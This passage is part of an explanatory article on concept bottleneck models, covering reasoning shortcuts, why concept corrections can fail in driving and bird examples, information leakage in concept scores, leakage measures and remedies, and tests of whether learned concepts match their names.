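| Set "pedestrian" to 1 | 0, 1 | stop | **go** |
| Set "red light" to 1, which is false | 1, 0 | stop | stop |

With the learned layer, the car will still go even if the passenger correctly enters everything on the road. When the extractor misses the pedestrian, correcting that mistake doesn't stop the car. Only a false edit does, so a passenger who discovers this learns to enter things that aren't there.

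The other two layers that fit the data are even worse. Both output "go" when the two concepts are on together, so the car would start moving even if the human only added the pedestrian and left "red light" alone. That same correction was harmless under the fixed rule.

A model with accurate concepts can still have a bad layer. Bortolotti and colleagues note that if two true concepts are strongly correlated in the data, the layer can use one in place of the other. If every pedestrian in the training images crossed at a red light, a car with a perfect extractor could still learn to stop only for red lights. It would then fail to stop for a pedestrian who crossed on green, even though it correctly reported that the pedestrian was there.

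### Feeding true concepts to trained models

Bortolotti and colleagues came close to measuring a full correction, although they do not call it one. In CBMs trained only on final labels, they replaced the extractor's output with true concept values, fed these to the learned layer, and scored the resulting labels. They first recoded the true values to fit the learned ones, using the same matching as for their concept scores. The table gives F1 scores for the labels. Clevr is a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, and a logical formula sorts the scenes into three classes.

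| Task | Labels from the model's own concepts | Labels from true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 0.62 | 0.42 |

In the sum task, which has no shortcuts, the true concepts worked perfectly. In the other three tasks, the models did much better with their own wrong concepts than with the true ones. For odd and even sums, the score with true digits was about the same as guessing.

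Two details of the method call for caution. In the odd-or-even task, the CBM had learned the digits so badly that matching its learned values to the true ones was close to arbitrary, which may account for some of the drop. A person correcting such a model would have the same trouble, since she would have to guess which value stands for which digit. For Clevr, the researchers tested the layer on 100 random combinations of concept values instead of the combinations in the test images, according to an earlier version of the paper.

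The researchers also added concept labels to the experiment whose training data had no pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, which avoids some of the matching problem. On the missing kind of pair, the CBM scored 0.40 with its own concepts and 0.31 with the true ones. The difference is within the variation between runs, but the true concepts clearly did not fix the model. When the researchers also trained the layer directly on true concepts and their labels, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.69 respectively, though the second varied widely (standard deviation 0.27).

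### When true values guarantee the right label

Let g be the true concept values of an image, β* the correct rule and β the model's inference layer. After a full correction, the model outputs β(g), which is the correct label if β(g) = β*(g). After a partial correction, the layer receives a mixture of true and predicted values, so it can output the wrong label even if β equals β* everywhere.

A correction is therefore guaranteed to help only if every value that reaches the layer is true, the layer treats that combination correctly, and the concepts contain everything that determines the label. Otherwise, a correction often still helps, but only because the errors happen to be isolated ones like the shop sign.

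In practice, people rarely meet the first condition. A passenger in a car that uses the full BDD-OIA concept list would have to check 21 concepts per frame. In the experiments of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people's edits lowered accuracy for experts and for lay people working with an accurate model, but helped lay people working with an inaccurate one.

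*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concludes that the benefit of a correction depends on the match between a concept's name and the score that a person edits, and it offers some direct evidence for this. The paper's method raises the scores of all concepts labelled as present in an image and then classifies the image again. In a control condition with deliberately mismatched edits, accuracy was 81.08% on the large photo collection ImageNet and 53.54% on bird photographs, well below the results when the edits matched the concepts' meanings. The control did not test mismatches that the model had learned by itself.

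### False answers to "what if" questions

People also edit concepts to find out how a model works. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes do-interventions, which set a concept to a chosen constant and can be used to estimate the concept's average effect on the label.

The passenger is on an empty road and wants to know what the car would do if someone stepped out, so she sets "pedestrian" to 1. With the learned layer, the label stays at "go", and she wrongly concludes that the car ignores pedestrians. The car stops for every pedestrian that its extractor detects, because a real pedestrian switches on "red light". With the fixed rule, the label changes to "stop", which correctly predicts the car's behavior but misleads her into believing that the car has a working pedestrian detector.

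Then she tries the scene with the pedestrian and the green signal. To see what the car would do without a red light, she sets "red light" to 0, and the label changes to "go". It looks as if the car had been waiting for the signal, even though the signal was green.

Averaging over many images does not remove the problem. The table uses the same 100 street images. Each entry shows how many percentage points the share of images labelled "stop" rises when a concept goes from absent in every image to present in every image. The first column of figures shows the effect of changing the road itself, by adding or removing real red lights and pedestrians, and the other columns show the effect of editing only the scores.

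| Concept | Real change on the road | Edits, correct extractor and rule | Edits, faulty extractor and fixed rule | Edits, faulty extractor and learned layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Pedestrian | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

For a well-grounded model, editing the scores gives the same answer as changing the road. For the faulty cars, the edits overstate the importance of red lights and understate that of pedestrians, which falls to zero in the last column. All of these figures can be derived from the models' definitions without an experiment. They describe the inference layer accurately, but it is a mistake to read them as facts about how the car responds to the street.

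### The ambulance

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, but must still stop for pedestrians, to illustrate the danger of reusing the car's extractor under a new rule.

Suppose this ambulance uses the faulty extractor and the same pedestrian is on the crossing. As before, the extractor outputs "red light" and no pedestrian. The emergency rule ignores the red light and, with no pedestrian in its input, outputs "go". The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though the rule is sound and nobody has edited anything.

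Setting "pedestrian" to 1 made no difference in the car but stops the ambulance, while setting "red light" to 0 sent the car forward but makes no difference in the ambulance.

Testing the model by editing its concepts would not reveal the fault. If an engineer entered an emergency, a red light and a pedestrian, the label would correctly be "stop". She could also use a logic solver to prove that the ambulance stops whenever "pedestrian" is 1, but the proof would be useless because the extractor never outputs that value. Marconato and colleagues raise this concern about formal verification in general, because a proof about named concepts relies on an extractor to supply their meaning. The engineer would need to test the model on images of real or simulated pedestrians to catch the fault.

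Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the models from their computer-generated driving task under an emergency rule, with the same concepts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Concepts | Labels, original rule | Labels, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| CBM with some concept labels | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

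All three got worse, as the theory predicts, but the size of the drop does not follow concept quality. The CBM had the best concepts but lost more than Logic Tensor Networks did. A network that used image features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, had the lowest concept score (0.43) and lost the least, falling from 0.90 to 0.81. The scores average over all four driving actions, so they do not measure how often an ambulance would have driven towards a pedestrian, and that outcome remains a deduction.

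Human concept labels could produce the same accident without any shortcut. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the annotators of the real BDD-OIA images marked pedestrians as present only if they were the reason the car stopped. In one frame, people are crossing in front of a car at a red light, but the annotation lists no pedestrians because the light was enough to explain the stop. An extractor that reproduced these annotations perfectly would output a red light and no pedestrians, so in an emergency the ambulance would run the light while people were crossing.

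## Information hidden in concept scores

A model can predict every concept correctly and still mislead people who read its concepts if its soft scores leak information about the label. Accuracy may not reveal this leakage, because a leaky model can score 100% on both labels and concepts.

### Two species with black wings

Suppose a model must tell apart two equally common bird species, A and B. Both have black wings, and "black wings" is the model's only concept. The extractor gives every bird of species A a score of 0.6 and every bird of species B a score of 0.9. The inference layer outputs "A" for scores below 0.75 and "B" for scores above it.

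| | Score for A | Score for B | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| After setting "black wings" to its true value | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Both scores are above 0.5, so the model correctly counts the wings as black in every photograph. But someone who knew only that a bird had black wings would have to guess its species, so the true concept allows a label accuracy of 50%. The model gets the other 50 percentage points from the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, which has nothing to do with the colour of the wings.

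A user looks at a bird of species A and sees that its wings are black, so she raises the "black wings" score from 0.6 to 1, and the label changes to "B". Both her edit and the extractor's original score correctly indicated black wings, but the edit erased the number that identified the species. The explanation doesn't help her because it gives "black wings" as the reason for both labels.

Joint training, which minimises label loss + λ × concept loss, can easily produce such a model. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which averages 0.31 over the two species. The hidden signal can reduce the label loss from ln 2, or 0.69, where the layer does no better than chance, to close to 0. The leaky model then has the lower total loss whenever λ is below about 2.2. A larger λ only pushes the two scores closer together. If they are 0.98 and 0.999 and the layer is steep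 enough to separate them, the concept loss averages 0.011, and the leaky model has the lower total loss for any λ up to about 65.

### Measuring leakage

Most measures of leakage come from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y in bits. For example, it is 1 bit if y is one of two equally common species. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses these quantities to define two kinds of leakage. In its formulas, c is a true concept value and ĉ is the model's score.

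Task leakage is information about the label that a score carries beyond what the true concept carries:

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

In the bird example, the score fully determines the species, while the true concept gives no information about it, so task leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Inter-concept leakage is information that two scores share beyond what the two true concepts share:

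max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Birds with black wings often have black tails too, so some overlap is natural, and the formula subtracts it. Parisini and colleagues suggest that models gain from the excess overlap because, if the extractor misjudges the tail, the layer can still recover the tail's colour from the "black wings" score.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage more simply, as the model's label accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. For the birds, leakage is 100% − 50% = 50 points. The paper also reports results for a real model that sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes using eight broad concepts. The true concepts allow an accuracy of only 60%, partly because T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops".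 An ordinary CBM reached 91.2%, so its leakage was 31 points. As the researchers replaced its concept scores with true values, its accuracy fell to about 60%.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that considers all the concepts together. It is the information that the scores add about the label for someone who already knows every true concept:

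I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate it by comparing the losses of two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts plus the scores. For the birds, the result is again 1 bit.

Two variations on the example show where these measures disagree. In one, the list also contains "long tail", which only species B has. The extractor scores it perfectly, but the layer still predicts the species from the "black wings" score. In the other, the list contains "black wings" and "hooked bill", which both species have. Each score is 0.6 or 0.9. The wing score depends only on whether the bird faces left or right, and the bill score equals the wing score for species A and differs from it for species B. Either score alone gives no information about the species, but a layer that compares them can identify the species of every bird.

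| Concepts on the list | Surplus accuracy | Task leakage of "black wings" | Inter-concept leakage | Measure of Makonnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black wings" only | 50 points | 1 | none possible | 1 bit |
| "Black wings" and "long tail" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Black wings" and "hooked bill" | 50 points | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

(The inter-concept figures count the overlap between true concepts as zero when a concept never varies.)

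When "long tail" is on the list, the true concepts determine the species, so neither the surplus nor Makonnen and colleagues' measure can detect leakage. Setting "black wings" to 1 still drops label accuracy to 50%. Parisini and colleagues' formulas detect the leakage in this case but not in the hooked-bill case, because they are computed on one or two concepts at a time and measure information about the label only in single scores. The hooked-bill case is contrived, and nobody seems to know how often trained models hide information this way.

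The information measures also don't show whether the inference layer uses the information in the scores. For example, an extractor may give less confident scores for the wings of species A because they are harder to see. The scores would then differ between the species, but an inference layer trained on true yes-or-no values could not have learned what that difference means.

Parisini and colleagues provide the stronger evidence that their measures track real damage. They compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, trained on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, both models got every concept and every label right. When given all the true concepts, one model still labelled everything correctly, but the accuracy of the other, which had higher leakage scores, fell by 67 points to about 33%. Across eight datasets or dataset versions, the accuracy lost in this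 way had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 with inter-concept leakage.

An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, depends on how well newly trained networks can predict one concept from the score of another. It did worse in the same comparison, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.82, and was well above zero for independently trained models with hard scores, which should have no leakage. Other researchers have had better results with it, so its reliability is still disputed.

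Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on simulated data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates usually rose and fell as expected, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The measure has not yet been tested on real images.

### Early experiments

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first demonstrations of leakage. The researchers' model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on images that contained no 4s or 5s. The true concept values were therefore the same for every image and gave no information about the label. Soft scores nevertheless predicted the label better than hard ones did. The researchers recommended using this gap as a warning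 that a list of concepts is wrong for its task.

They also warned that the obvious remedies were incomplete. Training the scores to be uncorrelated did not fully prevent leakage, because one score could still encode several concepts. Hard scores could leak too. A hard "black wings" score can separate species A from species B only by being wrong about one of them, but when there are many concepts, this error may barely lower average accuracy. If a model with 112 concepts encoded the species by getting one concept wrong on half of the images, its average concept accuracy would drop by less than half a percentage point.

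*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the test on artificial data with uninformative concepts. Soft scores gave high label accuracy, while hard scores lowered it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. The paper also tested running the extractor several times with random parts switched off and averaging the results, which gives a better estimate of the model's uncertainty. Averaging the soft scores gave higher accuracy than converting each score to yes or no before averaging, which suggests that the soft averages were again leaking information.

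Havasi and colleagues, also in 2022, connected leakage to concepts that do not fully determine the label. Makonnen and colleagues describe the Havasi group's remedy as making the concept scores hard and putting the missing information in a side channel of additional, unnamed yes-or-no values. The model also predicted the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could take the earlier ones into account. When a person corrected a concept, the model used random sampling to infer what the correction implied for the others. The drawback of the side channel is that part of each prediction bypasses the concepts that people can read.

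### Nothing in the objective forbids it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows directly from how developers train these models. The usual objective rewards correct labels and requires each score to predict its concept, but it doesn't limit what other information the score can contain. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. Logits, for example, have no upper limit. A logit of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993 and a logit of 9 to 0.9999. Both mean that the concept is almost certainly present, so the model can vary the logit between these values to encode other information.

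Their measurements support the argument. In pictures of a robot arm holding objects, the label was the object's shape, and the researchers left its horizontal position off the list of concepts, although it also affected the label. Once the concepts were known, the scores of an ordinary CBM removed 28% of the remaining uncertainty about the horizontal position. They also removed 7% of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which had no bearing on the label. On pictures of coloured shapes, the figure for an irrelevant property was 21%, so some leakage happens even when it doesn't help the model predict the label.

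Parisini and colleagues measured how design choices affect leakage. Leakage increased when training gave the concepts little weight and when the models used logits instead of probabilities. Raising the concept weight, λ, reduced leakage until roughly 10, above which the models began to learn the label badly or leak more. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the correct rule was not linear, using a linear inference layer increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the extractor then had to compute part of the rule and encode it in the scores.

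### Ways to remove leakage

**Hard scores** are the simplest remedy for leakage, but how much they reduce accuracy depends heavily on whether the list of concepts is complete. In the clothing experiment, two models with hard scores reached 52% and 58%, compared with 91% for the leaky CBM. After Kalampalikis and colleagues completed the list by adding three concepts about seasons, the same two designs reached about 91%, and the CBM with soft scores reached 92%.

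The same researchers also restricted which concepts each class could depend on, while keeping soft scores. For example, a T-shirt could depend only on "tops". This eliminated the surplus, and label accuracy was about 57%. But leakage is still possible, because a layer can use small differences in the "tops" score to tell T-shirts from shirts.

**Independent training** doesn't reward leakage, because the extractor never receives feedback about the label. It can also lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify 200 bird species from only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, and the independent model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with a side channel reached 73.3%.

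**Information-bottleneck penalties** limit how much information a score can carry. Almudévar and colleagues add a term that pulls each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and they add random noise to hide small differences between scores. In the bird example, the penalty would pull the scores for both species towards +3. The table compares an ordinary CBM with one under the strongest penalty. "Hidden information" is the share of the uncertainty about omitted, label-related properties that the scores remove beyond what the concepts already reveal.

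| Images | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed all the hidden information, and accuracy collapsed because the remaining concepts are weak predictors of the label. On the photograph datasets, it lowered accuracy by two to four points and barely changed concept accuracy, but it removed hardly any of the hidden information on CIFAR-10. The penalty made corrections more useful. As experimenters corrected more concepts, the error of ordinary CBMs sometimes rose, while penalised models improved. Weak or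 medium penalties worked best when some concepts stayed uncorrected.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the total information that the concept scores retain about the image. For a jointly trained CBM with soft scores on bird photographs, this lowered the Oracle Impurity Score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised label accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. On animal photographs, some models lost about a percentage point of accuracy. The explanation for the gains is uncertain. The reliability of the impurity score is disputed, and the paper's analysis found that ordinary CBMs sometimes retained less information about the image than the penalised ones, although the penalty should have the opposite effect.

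**A leakage loss** trains the model to reduce a measure of leakage. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the task leakage formula of Parisini and colleagues. They estimate it with smooth curves so that training can adjust the scores gradually. They also square the difference, so a score is penalized for carrying less information about the label than its concept should, as well as for carrying more. On news articles with pictures, adding this loss cut task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it. The full method also replaces the linear layer with one that learns a curve for each concept, which reduces the need for the scores to compensate for the limits of a linear layer.

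The next table compares the full method with independent training for a smaller and a larger version of the same pretrained network. The bird task has 15 species.

| Task and network | Independent: accuracy | Independent: task leakage | Leakage loss: accuracy | Leakage loss: task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller | 97.3% | 0.027 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| News, larger | 97.9% | 0.025 | 98.2% | 0.004 |
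| Birds, smaller | 66.2% | 0.032 | 79.3% | 0.026 |
| Birds, larger | 72.3% | 0.025 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

The new method was more accurate throughout, but on birds with the larger network it leaked more than independent training did. On the news task, it was the only method whose accuracy rose consistently as experimenters corrected more concepts. This is better evidence for the method than the leakage figures, because the researchers trained the model on nearly the same leakage measure they used to grade it. A loss computed on each score separately would also miss information spread over two scores, as in the hooked-bill example. Software supplied the "true" concept values for the news articles by comparing each text and image with a description of the concept. If those values already contained hints about the label, the measure would not count them as leakage.

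### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the goal of eliminating leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because people can't name and label everything that matters for a task. A model that uses only the listed concepts therefore loses a lot of accuracy. If users won't accept that loss, some information about the label has to reach the inference layer by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling where that information goes so that corrections don't destroy it.

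In the bird example, suppose the extractor outputs two numbers. One is an accurate "black wings" score, which is 1 for every bird. The other is unnamed and is 0 for species A and 1 for species B. The layer reads the species from the unnamed number, so label accuracy is still 100%, but setting "black wings" to 1 now changes nothing.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage benign and defines it by two conditions. The definition splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. R stands for all the remainders together, C for the true concepts, X for the image and Y for the label.

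- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything in the image that helps to predict the label and that the concepts leave out.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would, given everything else. The subscript −i means all concepts except i, and Ĉ stands for their learned representations.

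The model with two numbers meets both conditions. Its unnamed number supplies the 1 bit that the concept lacks, and its "black wings" score, like the true concept, adds nothing. The model with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 fails both, because an intervention overwrites all of its information about the species. However, the conditions describe only the representation, so a model can meet them and still respond badly to corrections if its layer uses the concepts wrongly.

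To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss to the training objective. For each training image, the procedure replaces all the concepts with their true values, recomputes the label and penalises any error. In the 0.6/0.9 model, the layer then receives the same input for both species, so this loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. In the model with two numbers, the loss can reach 0. Adding the loss to one type of model lengthened training by only 10%.

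A theorem in the paper shows that minimising this loss maximises I(Y; R | C), which brings about sufficiency, provided the layer is flexible enough. But the theorem assumes that interventions are already localised. The paper hypothesises that localisation arises because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the position where the true concept appears is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. In support, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any concept loss, inserting true concept values at chosen neurons during training. When the network later ran without these insertions, the neurons partly tracked the concepts. A neuron was more active for a random image with its concept than for one without it about 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

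The main experiment used the 22-concept bird task and a model with 500 unnamed numbers beside its 22 concept scores. Models with such a large side channel hardly responded to corrections when trained in the ordinary way. With the full-intervention loss, the model improved steadily as the experimenters corrected more concepts. Its accuracy before any corrections was 73.3%, against 47.6% for the independent model, and its concept scores were about as good as that model's. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models' linear layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the full-intervention loss, an average of only 2.0 were the same.

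These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are less convincing as evidence that users can rely on the explanations. For at least a quarter of the test photographs, the model with the side channel identified the right species and the independent model did not, and the 22 named concepts may not explain those successes. The comparison of weights doesn't settle this, because hundreds of unnamed inputs with small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its label when the list of concepts is incomplete.

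That reply is reasonable for a bird guide but harder to accept in a hospital. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. A leaky model might base its recommendation on hints of spread in the image, and a doctor who checked every concept would not see that it had. They conclude that developers should not use a concept-based model for such a task if no further concepts are available.

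Corrections can also improve accuracy for a misleading reason. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the matching vector. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, including the bird photographs, the vector that matched the truth carried more information about the label than the other one. In such a model, a user who correctly selects "present" improves the label partly because that choice picks the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. The full-intervention loss could encourage this in embedding models, since it rewards accurate labels only when every vector matches the truth.

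The argument for benign leakage also applies only to incomplete lists. If the true concepts determine the label, the remainders add nothing useful. The model that lost 67 points on the coloured shapes had a complete list, so its leakage had no benefit to offset the damage. Developers can test whether their list is complete by training several inference layers, from simple to very flexible, on the true concepts alone. If even the most flexible layer falls well short of the accuracy they need, the list is probably incomplete.

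When it is, the missing information is at least easier to measure in a separate side channel than when it is hidden in the concept scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the whole channel off at random during training, so that the model learns to work without it, and estimate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts. In the clothing task, their model reached 92.4% accuracy with a side channel, and a version trained without one reached 57.1%. A reviewer who sees both figures can tell that the eight concepts account for much less of the model's performance than its accuracy suggests.

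## Checking whether concepts mean what their names say

A reviewer can count shortcuts with a program like countrss to see which wrong concepts a model could learn. The reviewer has to test the trained model itself to find out what it did learn. The most direct test compares the model's predicted concepts with human concept labels on images it did not train on.

### Scoring each concept

Suppose pedestrians appear in 50 of 1,000 held-out scenes. A "pedestrian" output that never switches on is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95% even though it misses every scene with a pedestrian. Its recall, the share of scenes with pedestrians that it reports, is 0, which reveals the failure. Precision is the share of reported scenes that really contain pedestrians. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and by convention it is 0 for an output that never switches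 on.

The next table shows these measures for the faulty extractor from the 100 street images (40 with only a red light, 20 with only a pedestrian, 40 with neither).

| Output | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 80% | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

Both outputs have the same accuracy, but only one is useless. A confusion matrix also shows that all 20 scenes with only a pedestrian fall in the column for "red light only", so the reviewer knows that deleting a red light could delete a pedestrian.

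An average over many concepts can hide a fault in one of them. On the driving tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues average the F1 scores of all 21 concepts, so a model that predicted 20 of them perfectly but never predicted "pedestrian" would still score 0.95. It is safer to check each concept's score separately, starting with the concepts whose errors could hurt someone.

The test scenes also have to separate the concepts. If every pedestrian in them crosses at a red light, a "red light" output that also responds to pedestrians gets a perfect score. The reviewer needs scenes with a pedestrian and a green signal, and should report recall on them separately.

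Checking a rare concept takes many labels. A random sample of 200 frames contains about 10 pedestrians, and an output that misses a quarter of all pedestrians would still detect all 10 about 6% of the time. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence, the reviewer needs about 300 pedestrians with no misses. That takes about 6,000 random frames, or fewer if someone searches for footage of pedestrians.

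If annotators marked pedestrians only when the pedestrians were the reason for stopping, as they did for BDD-OIA, even perfect recall shows only that the model agrees with those labels. These scores also can't reveal leakage, because concept values of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "present".

### Concept collapse

Many shortcuts use fewer combinations of concepts than the data contain. Bortolotti and colleagues measure this as concept collapse:

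collapse = 1 − p / m.

Here m is the number of different concept combinations that occur in the test data or in the predictions, and p is the number of these combinations that the model predicts at least once.

If the test data contain all four driving scenes, the faulty extractor predicts only "neither" and "red light only", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A model that swaps the two concepts predicts all four combinations and has a collapse of 0, even though it gives a false explanation whenever only one concept is present.

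The measure also depends heavily on the test set. The 100 street images include no scene with both concepts, so m is 3 and the same faulty extractor scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. One accidental prediction also changes the score as much as a thousand would. If the extractor reported "pedestrian only" just once on the four-scene test set, its collapse would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

In an extreme case from *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a model sees three handwritten digits and learns only from the constraint that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this constraint every time by reading every digit as 0. The model then predicts only one of the 55 combinations that satisfy the constraint, so its collapse is 0.98.

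Bortolotti and colleagues applied these measures to five kinds of model on three tasks from their benchmark suite, rsbench. The first is digit addition with only 16 of the 100 pairs. In the second, the model sees pictures of coloured shapes and decides whether they all fit the same pattern, such as "all shapes have different colours". The third is the computer-generated driving task. Each cell gives the F1 score on labels, the F1 score on concepts and the collapse, averaged over ten runs.

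| Model | Digit addition | Coloured shapes | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.49 / 0.86 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.46 / 0.81 |
| CBM with some concept labels | 0.89 / 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.68 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.93 / 0.44 / 0.43 |
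| Network using CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.43 / 0.23 |

The CBM predicted concepts best on all three tasks, but it did not predict the task labels best on any of them. It was the only model given concept labels, for 100 digit examples, 20 shape examples and about 700 driving examples. On the coloured shapes, three models had no measurable collapse, yet their concept scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. High collapse is thus a reason to look for merged concepts, but low collapse is little evidence that the concepts are correct.

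The last two rows are weaker evidence than the rest because those networks have no concept outputs to score. The researchers instead used TCAV, which fits a linear classifier for each concept to a network's internal values. If the network stores a concept in a form that a linear classifier can't pick out, TCAV measures it inaccurately. The researchers warn that this can make both collapse and concept quality look worse than they are.

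### When new names are enough

A reviewer who finds that two concepts are cleanly swapped can exchange their names. Models that learn without concept labels often need their concepts matched to names anyway. The usual procedure compares every learned concept with every human-labelled one and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

Renaming works only if the learned concepts match the true ones up to the reordering and recoding that Bortolotti and colleagues allow for models with a learned inference layer. An output that switches on for both red lights and pedestrians does not meet this condition. Renaming it "reason to stop" would be accurate, but the output still would not distinguish red lights from pedestrians.

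Of the 26 shortcuts in the two-concept driving rule, only the clean swap meets the condition. Four others give each of the four scenes its own prediction but mix the concepts. In one of them, "red light" is always correct and "pedestrian" switches on when exactly one of the two is present. A lookup table over both outputs could recover the true scene, but renaming the outputs one at a time could not. The remaining 21 give some scenes the same prediction, so the true scene can't always be recovered. In the addition task with 16 pairs, renaming could repair only one of the 35 shortcuts.

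The Hungarian algorithm returns the best pairing even when every pairing is bad, so the reviewer should score the renamed concepts on new images. In the odd-or-even experiment, Deep Symbolic Learning scored only 0.07 on the digits after matching. Its collapse was 0.80, as it would be for a model that uses only two of the ten digit values. A self-explaining neural network, which also learns to reconstruct its input, had a collapse of 0.01 but scored only 0.49 on the digits.

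Renaming the concepts on the screen does not change the inference layer. After the names "pedestrian" and "red light" are swapped, a person who adds a pedestrian changes the output that the rule still uses as "red light". The car stops anyway, because its rule treats the two alike. The ambulance would drive on unless someone also reconnected the outputs to the right places in the emergency rule.

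### Which part of the image a score depends on

A reviewer can also test whether a concept's score depends on the part of the image that contains the concept. A saliency map estimates how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score. A locality test changes a whole region and reruns the extractor.

In the scene with a pedestrian and a green signal, the faulty extractor gives "red light" a score of 0.95. If the score drops to almost zero when the reviewer paints out the pedestrian, but stays at 0.95 when the reviewer paints out the signal, then it depends on the pedestrian. This test requires no concept labels, only a person who can locate the objects in the image, and a few images can be enough to reveal the fault.

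Passing the test proves much less than failing it. An output that responds to any traffic signal, red or green, depends on the right region but still has the wrong meaning. A concept such as "road is clear" has no region of its own to paint. Painting also produces images unlike any in the training data, so a score may change just because the image is unusual.

Simulated scenes avoid that last problem. The driving generator in rsbench renders a complete 3D scene from the concepts the user chooses, so a reviewer can test the extractor on pedestrians at green signals without painting over objects in an image.

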